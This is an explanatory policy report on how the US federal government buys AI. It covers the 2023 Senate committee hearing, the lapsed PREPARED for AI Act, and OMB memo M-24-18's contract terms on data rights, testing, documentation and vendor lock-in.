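# Buying AI for the US government: the Senate Homeland Security Committee's proposals and OMB memos M-24-18 and M-25-22

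## How federal agencies buy AI, and the Senate hearing of September 2023

Federal agencies buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies and use contracts to tell sellers what they require. Since 2022, Congress and the White House have tried to settle what those contracts must say about who may use the government's data, how an agency can change suppliers, what testing a product must pass, and what documents must come with it. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs ("the committee") oversees how agencies operate and how they buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues memos that direct federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many agencies buy through.

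### How a purchase works, and which rules govern it

A federal purchase has five stages. During planning, an agency works out what it needs, looks at what the market offers and finds the money. It then issues a solicitation, the document that invites vendors to bid and states the requirements. At award, the agency compares the bids, and a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to commit the government, signs with the winner. During administration, while the contract runs, the agency checks the work, pays for it, agrees on changes with the vendor and decides whether to use an option to extend. At closeout, the agency and the vendor settle remaining payments and obligations, including what happens to data and access.

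An agency has most of its bargaining power in the first two stages, while vendors are still competing. If it forgets to ask for its data in a usable format then, it may have to negotiate for it years later with a company that no longer faces competition.

Four kinds of rule affect how federal agencies buy AI, and they differ considerably in scope and durability. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), second in the table, is the main rulebook for federal purchasing.

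| Instrument | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whoever Congress names, often an agency | Until Congress amends or repeals it, or until an end date in the text |
| FAR | Executive agencies, and vendors through the clauses it prescribes | Until regulators amend it, normally after public notice and comment |
| OMB memo | Federal agencies | Until OMB rescinds or replaces it |
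| Contract clause | The agency and the vendor that sign | The life of the contract, and sometimes beyond |

A vendor that ignores an OMB memo breaks no law. The memo's terms apply to the vendor only when an agency writes them into a solicitation or contract, which takes time. The National Law Review explained that OMB's 2025 memo on buying AI covered solicitations from 180 days after its release, along with option periods on existing contracts.

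Memos are also easy to undo. OMB rescinded and replaced the memos on using and buying AI that it had issued under President Biden, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). A later OMB memo expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Executive orders are just as easy to undo. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order of October 2023, which contained over 100 requirements for agencies, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Statutes last longer, though they often work by directing someone else to act. For example, Congress can order regulators to rewrite the FAR, as Gary Peters, then the committee's chairman, proposed in 2024 in the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act*.

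### The Advancing American AI Act

Both of OMB's memos on buying AI are based on one such instruction, in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act started in the committee as a separate bill in April 2021, according to LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021). It became law on December 23, 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, the *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022).

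In section 7224(d), Congress told OMB to develop "an initial means" of ensuring that contracts for AI systems and services align with the government's guidance on AI. Congress also listed subjects that the contracts should address, including privacy and civil liberties, the ownership and security of data that contractors handle for the government, and the protection of training data and algorithms against tampering.

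Congress did not specify the form of the "means" required by section 7224(d), and OMB chose a memo. OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) tied contracts to the Biden administration's guidance on AI use and cited Biden's executive order as a second source of authority. After the change of president, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) replaced that memo. By then, the executive order was no longer in force and there was new guidance on AI use, but section 7224(d) was still law.

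### Peters's case for buying as a way to set standards

On September 14, 2023, between the Act and the first of those memos, the committee held a hearing on what AI contracts should include. The committee's transcript, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), covers two hours and five witnesses. Rayid Ghani teaches machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Fei-Fei Li is the Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, a dataset that did much to launch modern computer vision. Devaki Raj co-founded CrowdAI, a computer-vision start-up that sold to the government. William Roberts had run acquisition for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, invited the fifth witness, the journalist Michael Shellenberger.

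Peters opened by saying, without giving a source, that commercial vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools in federal agencies. He added that private industry had no standard way of evaluating AI systems for risk or trustworthiness. He concluded that federal purchasing offers "a unique opportunity to shape standards" across the private sector (Peters, 2023, *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*). The reasoning is that if such a large customer asks every bidder for the same evidence, bidders will start producing it for their other customers too. In written testimony titled *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Li (2023) went further, arguing that purchasing could set norms more immediately and directly than any regulation Congress might pass.

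The argument depends on companies wanting the government's business on the terms it sets. Roberts (2023), who had spent years trying to attract companies new to federal work, cautioned that terms strict enough to scare off most companies might be a worse mistake than terms too vague to mean anything.

Paul's doubts were of another kind. A federal appeals court had found days earlier that officials had likely violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove posts, and Paul feared that AI would let the government do the same thing faster. He did not oppose contracting rules and called them good. But he asked how they could fix anything while the two parties disagreed about what the First Amendment forbids, and how he could oversee contracts at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, when it would not answer his requests for documents. (The Supreme Court reversed the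 appeals court in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the Constitution.)

Shellenberger told a longer version of the same story, starting with surveillance programs after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *AI For The People*, Shellenberger (2023) asked Congress to defund contractors that advocate wider censorship and to watch more closely those that build AI tools. His one proposal directly about purchasing, which he took from the Federal Trade Commission, was to use the government's buying power to give users, instead of platforms, control over content filters.

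Neither man said much about data terms or testing. Their objection does reveal a real gap in Peters's case, one I think any purchasing rule has. An agency can still use a well-tested, well-documented tool for a bad purpose, and a rule about how to buy does little to prevent that.

### Testing and documentation

The witnesses had the most to offer on testing, because two of them had seen it go wrong. Ghani had worked with police departments on early intervention systems, which try to identify officers at risk of using unjustified force. In their requests for proposals, the departments asked about uptime and whether users could log in, but not whether the system reduced police shootings. Ghani said buyers measure these mechanics because they are easy to measure.

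Raj gave the example of a model that CrowdAI built to find remote airstrips used by drug traffickers in South America. It found all of them, but it also flagged many dirt roads, which, like the airstrips, are long, straight and clear of vegetation. The model had perfect recall (the share of real airstrips that it finds) but poor precision (the share of its finds that are real airstrips). An agency whose contract specified only recall would have had to accept a tool that swamped its analysts with false alarms.

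Raj's written testimony recommends testing AI products twice, during the solicitation and again after delivery, with people examining individual results as well as the overall score. An agency would therefore need its own test data before inviting bids. Raj also wanted government-wide testing standards, because the officials who choose between bids can rarely check a vendor's claims. A company that overpromises risks only losing the bid, while the government bears the cost if the product fails.

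A model that passes testing may still need retraining later. Starting in 2018, CrowdAI used drone imagery to map wildfires for the California Air National Guard. Its models did very well in the forests of northern California, but they needed retraining when a drone with a different sensor was used over a suburban fire. CrowdAI had written retraining into the contract, so nobody had to arrange an extension during a disaster. Raj recommended that all AI contracts do the same. The example holds up even though vendors earn money from retraining.

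Roberts thought agencies could make safety requirements effective by using them to choose a contractor and to measure its performance afterwards. JAIC had asked bidders for a quality control plan showing how they would follow the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI. He wrote that either use requires clear and objective definitions of what counts as responsible. Senator James Lankford then asked the panel for a concise definition of responsible use and remarked on "a long pause", according to the committee's transcript. Raj eventually offered equal benefit and protection for all Americans. Li said that the answer depends on the use. Both replies were reasonable, but neither was specific enough for a contracting officer to use in a solicitation.

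Ghani had the most usable answer to this problem. About 80 percent of what an agency should require, he estimated, could be standard across government, namely the questions it puts to vendors. The other 20 percent, the values and goals a system should serve, has to come from the particular program. Ghani's written testimony, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023), turns the standard part into nine items for a template that agencies could attach to any request for proposals:

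- how the vendor built the system, and what it designed the system to optimize for
- what tests the vendor ran to check that it does so
- which kinds of people it works for, and whom it fails
- how long trials lasted, and how effectiveness changed over time
- the risks, with a plan for each
- any extra data needed to measure fairness, such as race or income
- how to compare the system with the human decisions it would support or replace
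- how the vendor explains outputs, so that people whom a decision harms can contest it
- a plan for continuous improvement

Li asked for some of the same information, and also for how the vendor designed, collected and annotated the dataset. She gave the example of credit-scoring tools, which make more mistakes about Americans from poor minority communities because those applicants' credit histories contain less data. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, but a description of the training data, together with the information Ghani wanted on whom the system fails, could help a buyer catch it.

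Raj was more cautious about starting from common standards and warned that they would be inadequate unless agencies tied them to specific uses. She and Roberts also disagreed about existing products. Raj considered "ready-to-use" AI a fallacy for most government missions, since commercial models have not been trained on the government's data. Roberts compared some existing narrow tools to ripe fruit lying in the grass, which rots because no one picks it up. They may have had different products in mind, since software that automates routine office work is probably easier to adapt to government use than software that analyzes drone footage.

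### Training the people who buy

Roberts thought most of this depended on staff. He wanted mandatory AI training for everyone in federal acquisition, covering three subjects: the technology, the market, and contract terms specific to AI. The AI Training Act, a 2022 law that Peters co-wrote, set up a training program for employees who buy and manage AI, but Roberts thought it covered only the first subject. He gave the example of how agencies usually work in sequence, with budget staff handing over to contracting staff and testers joining at the end. At JAIC he had needed testers, ethics staff and end users involved during planning. He also asked Congress to give civilian agencies more of the flexible contract types that the Defense Department had, but warned that untrained officers would not use them.

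Ghani agreed on the need and suggested that universities help at first and that agencies build their own capacity later. He favored adding AI to each agency's existing staff training over creating one central team, which would have to learn every agency's business. Li said Stanford had already tailored a course for GSA.

Senators Peters and Lankford disagreed more sharply, over Peters's bill to put a chief AI officer in every agency. Lankford objected that such an officer's job would be to increase the use of AI, and compared the post to a screwdriver representative.

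### Data rights and lock-in

The hearing covered the other two matters in less detail. Peters had worried that vendors might train commercial models on federal data, but none of the witnesses proposed a contract term to allow or forbid it. When Lankford asked who should own the intellectual property in a system built for the government, Raj recalled that CrowdAI and JAIC had negotiated separate licenses for the architecture, the model and the government's data. That is the only concrete case in the record, and she did not say what the licenses contained.

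Roberts discussed these rights most fully, in a single paragraph of his written testimony. He advised agencies to consider separately the rights to the input data, the output data, the untrained model, the trained model and the underlying infrastructure. He warned that an agency drives away good companies if it insists on rights it does not need, and that giving up rights it does need locks it into one supplier and raises its costs sharply. He did not say which rights agencies need. At the hearing he also cautioned against overprotecting data, which he had seen kill projects, and mentioned synthetic data as a workaround for health records. Raj wanted agencies to give vendors more curated data, and sooner. Both were probably right about what makes a model work, but the more data a vendor receives, the more it matters what the contract lets the vendor do with it afterwards.

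Vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier because switching would cost too much or is technically blocked, got the least attention of the four. Ghani listed the usual causes: needlessly long contracts, systems that cannot export data or exchange it with other systems, and hidden charges for scaling or customizing. He named no agency that was locked in. Lankford came closest to giving an example when he described a weapon system delivered about five years earlier, whose software was all built on a version of Windows that no longer received updates.

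Raj's advice makes the problem harder. A contract that pays the vendor to keep retraining a model keeps the model useful but also makes the vendor harder to leave, unless the agency holds the trained model and the data in a form another company can use. No senator asked Raj or Ghani about that.

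## The PREPARED for AI Act of 2024

Nine months after the hearing, Peters put its ideas into a bill. On June 11, 2024, he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican from outside the committee, introduced S. 4495, the PREPARED for AI Act. A committee spokesperson said it would be the first law to codify guardrails for AI in public purchasing, according to Government Executive's *Senators look to mitigate risks in AI procurement*. The bill would have put into statute much of the contract content that the Advancing American AI Act had left to OMB.

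On July 31, 2024, the committee replaced the whole June text of the bill with a narrower version. It sent this version, the reported text, to the full Senate, and the U.S. Senate printed both versions together in December.

### High-risk use cases

Most of the reported text's safeguards apply only to a "high-risk use case". The label depends on what an agency does with an AI system and not on how the system works. A use is high risk if the system's output is a principal basis for either of these:

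- a decision with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on access to things like education, housing, credit and jobs, or on access to critical government services
- a decision that substantially affects, or could affect, the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure (including voting systems) or strategic assets such as classified information

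How a use is classified depends heavily on the phrase "principal basis". A model that ranks benefit claims would probably count as a principal basis for decisions if staff simply follow the ranking, but it might not if a caseworker reads every file and treats the score as one item among several. Each agency's chief AI officer would run the classification process, and an agency that wants to avoid paperwork has a reason to describe its software as merely advisory. The bill relies mainly on public disclosure to check this. Agencies would have to list each use's risk level in a public inventory with a brief explanation, and GAO would report every year for five years on whether they were classifying uses properly.

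### The required contract terms

Starting one year after enactment, an agency could not buy AI for a high-risk use until it had written certain terms into the contract. Section 4(b) lists them:

- disclosure of the AI's intended purpose and any potential risks
- notice of any "adverse outcome", with an explanation of the cause and any data directly connected to it
- use of the latest AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which companies otherwise follow voluntarily
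- retention of rights to government data, including modified versions of it
- protection of that data against unauthorized disclosure and against use to train or improve commercial products
- isolation of non-public government data from all other data, for example on separate machines or in copies with strict access controls
- evaluation and testing suited to the use, on an ongoing basis
- whatever documentation the agency needs and requests

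Under the bill, a hallucination counts as an adverse outcome only if it leads to a listed harm, such as a death, damage to property, the wrongful denial of a benefit or the failure of an agency's mission. The agency or company that first noticed the problem would have to tell the other promptly, and OMB would have a year to write the procedure.

The data terms address the concern Peters had raised at the hearing about vendors training on federal data. They cover "government data", defined as anything an agency collects, processes, maintains, disseminates or manages, including data that others report to it. But the drafting is loose. The terms appear under a requirement to "disclose to the agency sufficient descriptive information" about data ownership, so a vendor could argue that it only owes the agency a description, though the committee clearly meant more than that. The word "unauthorized"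 also leaves it unclear whether an agency could agree to let a vendor train on its data. It probably could, in which case the term bars training only without the agency's consent.

Roberts had advised agencies to treat rights to the data, the model and the infrastructure separately. Section 4(b) covers only the data. If a vendor tuned its model on an agency's records, the agency would keep the records, but the bill would not require the contract to give it the tuned model.

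The committee also weakened the suspension term considerably. In the June version, the contract had to give the agency "the right" to suspend the AI, temporarily or permanently, if its risks became unacceptable or if the vendor fell out of compliance with NIST's framework. In the reported text, the contract must provide that the agency "may consider" suspending it if the risks outweigh the benefits, with minimal impact on unrelated services. An agency doesn't need a contract term to consider suspension, but it does need one to suspend the AI without a dispute over breach and payment. Standard federal clauses already let the government end most contracts for its own convenience, which reduces the loss, but ending a contract is an awkward way to pause a system for a month.

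### Documents, tests and waivers

Section 7(b) sets out five documents that an agency must get before it buys or uses AI for a high-risk purpose:

- a description of the types of data used for training, whether any of it is licensed, what safety, bias and fairness problems it may cause, and any mitigation
- a description of the methods used to evaluate performance for the intended use
- evidence that the company has evaluated and managed the risks
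- information on how data is collected, managed and protected
- the system's known limitations, with guidelines on intended use where applicable

The chief AI officer decides whether the documents are good enough, and the company must update them after any material change.

The second document covers methods but not results, so under the reported text a vendor could satisfy the requirement by explaining how it measured recall, without giving the figure. The June version was much stricter. For uses of medium risk and above, it required figures for accuracy, precision, recall and fairness, along with results on test datasets. Those figures would have revealed the false alarms from Raj's airstrip detector. An agency could still demand them under the reported text, because under section 4(b) its senior officials must consider whether a contract needs extra terms, but someone at the agency would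 have to know to request them.

The bill also leaves a gap in who must supply the documents. It defines a "developer" as a party that designs, codes or produces AI, or materially modifies someone else's, and a "deployer" as one that operates it, for itself or for another party. Section 7(b) requires the deployer to supply the documents, in consultation with developers, "if the deployer is not the agency". But when an agency buys software and runs it with its own staff, the agency is the deployer, and section 7(b) doesn't name anyone else to submit them. The June definition of deployer avoided this problem by also covering companies that "provide" AI. The documentation term in section 4(b) might fill the gap if the contracting officer wrote it to bind the developer.

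Before deploying a high-risk system, the agency would have to test it "in an operational, real-world setting", with safeguards for privacy, security and civil rights. The test has to show that the system can meet its objectives and, as far as practicable, how likely and how severe adverse outcomes would be. Section 7(d) also requires staff training, rules on human involvement, plain-language notice about decisions the AI helps make and, where appropriate, consultation with the people affected. The agency must also determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If they don't, and the risks can't be mitigated, the agency "may decide to reevaluate" the use, but the provision doesn't expressly forbid going ahead.

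The test comes before deployment, which can be well after the contract is signed. Raj had also wanted testing during the solicitation, when the government would lose only time if the result were bad. The reported text allows these early tests but does not require them.

An agency head or a designated deputy could waive any of the section 7(d) steps for a particular use. The waiver would need a written determination, based on a risk assessment by a human, that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably impede critical operations or not be in the interest of national security. Congress and OMB would have to receive it within 15 days. After a year, the agency would have to comply or stop using the system. The June version allowed renewals, though it also required every waiver to serve national security. The waivers would not apply to the contract terms in section 4(b)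 or the five documents.

### Deadlines

| Time after enactment | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 60 days | OMB sets up a council of chief AI officers |
| 120 days | No agency may develop or buy any AI until it has a chief AI officer and, at the largest agencies, a governance board |
| 180 days | Agencies have a process for identifying high-risk uses |
| 270 days | Section 7 applies to AI already in use |
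| 1 year | Section 4(b) contract terms, the five documents, ongoing monitoring, and OMB guidance with a model purchasing template |
| 15 months | Regulators finish reviewing and updating the FAR |
| 18 months | The real-world test and the other steps before deployment |

The bill's deadlines are awkwardly ordered. Agencies would have to put the new terms in contracts three months before the FAR had to reflect them. OMB could issue its template, which resembles the standard questionnaire that Ghani wanted, as late as the day agencies needed it. Section 7 would begin to apply after 270 days to systems already in use, although its testing duty starts at 18 months. Presumably the later date would govern testing, but the bill does not reconcile the two.

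### Lock-in and the purchasing pilots

The bill contains very little on vendor lock-in. Section 4(a) requires the council that writes the FAR to update its rules on planning AI purchases. The updates must cover ten topics, including "interoperability requirements," environmental impact and cybersecurity. The bill does not define interoperability, which ordinarily means that systems can exchange data. This helps an agency connect a product to its other software but doesn't guarantee that the agency can take its data and tuned model to a competitor. Neither the contract terms nor the five documents cover data export, help with switching suppliers, or pricing. The bill leaves regulators to decide whether to address the causes of lock-in that Ghani had listed.

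The purchasing pilots do more for competition, though mostly before an agency commits to a vendor. Section 9 only recommends that large agencies consider setting up labs to try out new buying methods. Section 10 would let agencies buy commercial technology, including AI, in three phases:

1. Selected companies get up to a year to show that their idea is feasible and useful.
2. Those that continue get up to another year to try it on a small scale and to agree with the agency on who owns the intellectual property.
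3. Successful companies can receive the rest of the money for full implementation. If none is suitable, the agency can end the solicitation and start again.

An agency could therefore compare several working products and settle ownership while it still had alternatives, which is an improvement on choosing between written proposals. Each contract could be worth up to $25 million.

Section 11 covers research and prototype contracts of up to $10 million. It favors small businesses and lets agencies tailor intellectual property terms. An agency could also give a follow-on contract to a company that successfully completed the first project, if the original announcement provided for one. This makes sense when the prototype works, but it can also lead to lock-in. Roberts had asked for more flexible contracts for civilian agencies, and these sections would have allowed some. The authority for both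 pilots would expire five years after the FAR changes that put them into effect.

### What else the committee changed

The June bill had at least four risk levels (unacceptable, high, medium and low) and some documentation rules for every level. The July substitute kept only the high-risk category and dropped a requirement that vendors describe a model's architecture and estimate its energy use. It also changed OMB's role, which was to "ensure" that agencies carried out the Act within a year in the June bill and to "facilitate" this in the substitute.

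The June bill would also have overridden any conflicting requirement in the guidance that the 2022 Act required from OMB. The reported text drops that sentence without replacing it. The deletion probably mattered little in law, since a statute overrides an OMB memo, but it left agencies to work out for themselves where the bill and the guidance conflicted. By September 2024, while the bill was still pending, OMB had issued its first memo on buying AI, M-24-18.

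Another change removed the independent regulatory agencies from the bill, which is at odds with the committee's own case for legislating. The committee's report, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024), gives three examples of harm. In one, a mortgage-approval algorithm turned down applicants of color with backgrounds similar to those of white applicants, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency lacked insight into how it scored them. Federal law classes that agency as an independent regulator, so the bill as reported would not have covered it. In another, a drug-addiction score from a model used in several states led to patients being wrongly denied painkillers. Only the third example involved a federal body using AI. The committee blamed a faulty translation tool used in an immigration court for the wrongful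 denial of an Afghan refugee's asylum claim.

Both versions address agencies buying a good tool for a bad purpose, which contract terms can't prevent. Section 8 of the reported text bans three uses: reading emotions from faces, using biometric data to sort people by inferred traits such as race or religion and then acting against them, and social scoring that may lead to discrimination. The committee added an exception for estimating age in child sexual abuse investigations. It also removed a fourth ban, on any other use that an agency had found to pose an unacceptable risk.

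### The vote and the cost

No Republican on the committee voted for the bill, even after it was narrowed. The eleven senators present agreed to the substitute by unanimous consent, then approved the bill 8 to 3, with Paul, Lankford and Rick Scott of Florida opposed. Four absent Republicans registered their opposition by proxy, for the record only. Tillis was the bill's only Republican sponsor.

Their reasons for opposing the bill are mostly unclear. According to a summary by the law firm Akin on JD Supra (2024), Peters spoke of "substantive concerns" among Republican colleagues and promised to work with them, but the summary does not explain the concerns. The committee's report contains no minority views. Lankford had objected at the hearing to a chief AI officer in every agency, which section 6 would have required, and this may partly explain his opposition.

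Supporters' views are better documented. When Peters and Tillis introduced the bill, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, praised its transparency and risk evaluation rules in the committee's *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*. The AI Procurement Lab argued that the traditional purchasing goals of price, competition and innovation don't adequately address AI risk. The engineers' association IEEE-USA and the Transparency Coalition also backed the bill. By the committee vote, so did IBM, which sells to the government. In the committee's *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*, IBM's executives endorsed the "risk-based approach" and echoed Peters's argument that federal buying power can set standards. IBM's support is some evidence against Roberts's fear that strict terms would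 scare companies off, though a large, established contractor can handle paperwork that a start-up can't.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the bill would cost $86 million in outlays over 2025–2029. The two optional pilots account for $77 million, assuming that agencies would start one contract of the maximum size each year under each pilot. The remaining $9 million covers policy development and reports. The estimate, which the committee reprinted, has no separate line for field-testing every high-risk system. CBO may have assumed that agencies would do this testing anyway, but if it didn't, $9 million looks low.

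### How the bill lapsed, and what followed

The committee filed its report on December 16, 2024, four and a half months after the vote. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar that day as number 697, the last action on it in the U.S. Senate record. It expired without a floor vote when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

Republicans now held the Senate, and Paul, who had voted against the bill, became chairman. The committee's *Business Meeting* (2026) agenda still listed him as chairman in August 2026, with Peters as the senior Democrat. Peters does not appear to have reintroduced the bill. The two men could work together on other legislation. The committee's *Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Advances Legislation and Nominations* announced 15 bills, several of them approved 13 to 0.

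In June 2025, Peters and Scott, a Republican, introduced a different kind of purchasing rule, the No Adversarial AI Act. A federal council would keep a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that agencies could not use, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). The Record's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban federal agencies from using DeepSeek* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the immediate concern. In July 2026 the committee received another bill, S. 5057, to keep certain AI models out of the federal government, according to PolicySoup's *Prohibit the use of certain artificial intelligence models across the Federal Government* (2026). Both proposals concern which products an agency may use. A list of banned products is easier to write than a contract, and Scott's change of sides suggests it is also easier to agree on, but it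 doesn't help an agency get its data back after buying a permitted product.

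## OMB's first memo on buying AI: M-24-18, September 2024

While the PREPARED for AI Act waited for a floor vote, OMB gave agencies their first government-wide instructions on what to put in AI contracts. Shalanda Young, OMB's director, signed M-24-18 on September 24, 2024, and the Biden administration announced it on October 3. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) notes that the government bought more than $100 billion of IT products and services in 2023 and argues that spending on this scale could speed up advances in AI.

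M-24-18 is the companion to M-24-10, a March 2024 memo on how agencies use AI. M-24-10 set minimum safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. OMB presumed that these categories include AI used to screen tenants, value homes and diagnose patients, according to Mondaq's *OMB Issues Memo to Guide Agency Use of AI*. Agencies can't apply the safeguards to AI they buy unless the vendor provides information and access, and M-24-18 was meant to secure both by contract.

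How binding each provision is depends on its verb. Agencies have to follow provisions that use "must" or "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation. If a provision says "must consider", officials have to think about a term but can still leave it out. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) notes in a footnote that even a plain "must" binds only agencies.

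### What the memo covers

M-24-18 applies to nearly all executive agencies, including the independent regulators that the committee had removed from its bill. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, for example, would have to follow it when buying AI. But the memo would not cover the mortgage-approval algorithm in the committee's report, because government-sponsored companies, rather than the agency, used it.

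The memo excludes the intelligence community and any AI that an agency buys as a component of a national security system. It also excludes most AI for research, as well as AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while doing other work.

Another exclusion, from the Advancing American AI Act, applies to common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Agencies should consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that corrects spelling is probably exempt, but probably not if the agency orders a customized version or buys it mainly for its AI functions.

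Contractors can also add AI to a product that an agency has already bought. Under M-24-18, agencies should require contractors to notify them before adding new AI features, and should consider asking bidders to disclose AI even when the solicitation doesn't mention it. OMB's example is a consultant who uses an AI traffic forecast to recommend which roads to repair. The bill's list of contract terms had no equivalent.

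### Data rights

An agency must include contract terms that clearly state which property and rights belong to the government and which to the contractor. It must also work out what rights its mission requires, then check that the vendor's license and terms of service state the rights the agency needs over its own data and "any derived products".

OMB defined derived products broadly to include whatever a contractor makes by cleaning or labeling agency data for a model, and any model or service developed with that data. If a vendor tunes a model on an agency's benefit claims, the contract therefore has to be clear about who has rights to the tuned model. The bill would have protected the claims data but not the model. OMB left the division of rights to negotiation, so a contract that plainly gives the vendor the model and the agency a two-year license could comply if the agency had decided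 it needed nothing more.

OMB listed the more specific data terms, including the ban on training, as best practices. It advised agencies to stop contractors from using agency data to train AI without consent. The contract also "should permanently prohibit" using the agency's inputs, or the system's outputs, to further train AI that is publicly or commercially available. Together, these terms suggest that an agency could agree to the training of a model for its own use, but not of a product that the vendor sells to others. The wording is clearer than the bill's ban on "unauthorized" use, but a contracting officer could leave the ban out, whereas the bill's term would have been compulsory for high-risk uses. The law firm Crowell & Moring also described the ban to clients as a best practice in *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024).

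Another best practice is that vendors should collect and retain agency information only when the contract's purposes reasonably require it. The limit covers prompts, outputs, models, and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The bill would have gone further by requiring vendors to isolate non-public government data from all other data. OMB required only that contracts address who gets which level of access.

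That requirement is part of section 4(c)(iv), on data management, which is mandatory. Contracts must also address disclosure when the training data includes copyrighted material, but OMB did not specify how detailed the disclosure should be. Most large language models were trained on copyrighted text, so a vendor that merely confirms this tells the agency little it didn't know. A buyer worried about lawsuits would learn more from the bill's question of whether the material was licensed.

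Vendors had objected to requests about training data before OMB wrote the memo. OMB's *Responsible Procurement of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (March 2024) gave the public 30 days to comment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied that the government should not request any specific training data. It argued that procurement officials could not work through the data, that reviewing it would not answer questions about a model's outputs, and that data sets and weights are trade secrets.

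OMB gave the Chamber part of what it wanted. Most of the memo's provisions on training data cover information about the data, such as its source and quality, rather than the data itself. But OMB also told agencies that they may consider requesting training logs detailed enough to reproduce or verify the training, and that trained model artifacts should be available for their review. These logs and artifacts come close to the material the Chamber wanted to protect, though neither provision is mandatory. The Chamber was right that nobody at an agency will read billions of web pages. Its second argument is weaker, because a description of the data can show which people a model is likely to fail, as in Li's example of credit scores.

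The software trade group SIIA wanted OMB to bar agencies from publishing sensitive vendor information (*Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association*, 2024). M-24-18 contains no such rule, although the Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Senate bill would have given vendors more protection by requiring agencies to secure vendors' documents and use them only to assess the AI and to identify harms and security threats.

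### Vendor lock-in

The bill left lock-in almost entirely to the regulators who write the FAR. OMB addressed it in section 5(a) with six principles that contracts must reflect "where relevant and practicable".

| What the vendor agrees to | How this lowers the cost of switching |
|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge by explaining the system, training agency staff and documenting what a successor would need | A new vendor can build on the system without first working out how it operates |
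| Make data and models portable, for example by handing over documentation when the contract ends | The agency can reuse them without paying for conversion or a second storage system |
| Give the agency appropriate rights to code, data and models first produced under the contract | The agency can lawfully let a competitor run, change or retrain them |
| Offer clear license terms that don't unduly restrict reasonable use | The agency knows before signing what the license would prevent it from doing later |
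| Disclose prices over the system's whole life and charge no egress fees, which are charges for taking data out | The agency can compare the cost of staying with the cost of leaving, and gets its data back for free |
| Allow the agency to share those prices with other agencies | Buyers can see what others pay, so an existing supplier has less room to overcharge |

The third principle is probably the most valuable. OMB borrowed its wording from the FAR's definition of "unlimited rights", which lets the government use material for any purpose and permit others to do so. But OMB asked only for "appropriate rights" that address those uses, so an agency can accept narrower rights. The principle also covers only what the vendor first produces under the contract. If a vendor adapts its own commercial model, the agency may get the adaptation and still need a license for the original model. The U.S.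 Chamber wanted agencies to buy AI through commercial procedures whenever possible, and in such purchases the government normally takes the license that the vendor offers the public.

OMB also addressed the lock-in that could follow from Raj's advice on retraining. As a best practice, OMB recommends that contracts keep the system's components and underlying code available to the agency for as long as it needs them, for instance to retrain the model.

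Before choosing a vendor, agencies should assess how well its product exchanges data and models with other systems, and OMB strongly encouraged them to include this in their evaluation criteria. It also suggested favoring vendors that offer open-source licenses and avoid bulk discounts, bundling and minimum spending commitments. An agency that gives up bulk discounts pays more now for the freedom to switch vendors, which it may never use. In an appendix, OMB recommended shorter contracts, separate contracts for different parts of a system, and requirements that don't depend on a particular model, so that a project can swap one model for another.

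These terms are far more extensive than the bill's. But OMB could not match the bill's two purchasing pilots, because a memo cannot create new contracting authority. OMB could only point agencies to prototypes, pilots and flexible agreements that the law already allowed.

### Vendor information and testing

For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, agencies must get the information they need to monitor the system and carry out M-24-10's safeguards. They must consider whether the vendor has to supply any of these eight categories:

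- performance figures, including real-world results for particular demographic groups
- the source, quality and suitability of the training data
- evaluations of the program in which the AI is used, with methods and results
- the source and quality of the testing data, and how far it overlaps with the training data
- how the system uses, changes and retains input data, and whether the vendor can see it
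- the version, capabilities and safeguards of the underlying models, as far as the vendor has this information
- the intended purpose, likely unintended consequences and known limitations
- measures of how well the system protects stored data and data in transit

An agency could consider all eight and require none, unless law or policy obliges it to have the information. In that case, the agency must ask for it in the solicitation or contract. This exception is broad because M-24-10 requires impact assessments and independent evaluations, and Young noted that agencies need information about both performance and data to complete them.

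The performance figures address a weakness in the bill, which would have required evaluation methods but not results. The bill also left a gap over who supplies documents when an agency runs purchased software itself, which OMB avoided by applying its terms to vendors generally. But the bill would have made its five documents compulsory, while OMB's list mostly gives officials things to consider. OMB also did not write a standard questionnaire like Ghani's. It told the council of chief AI officers to consider collecting templates and sample clauses for agencies to share, whereas the bill would have required OMB to issue a model template.

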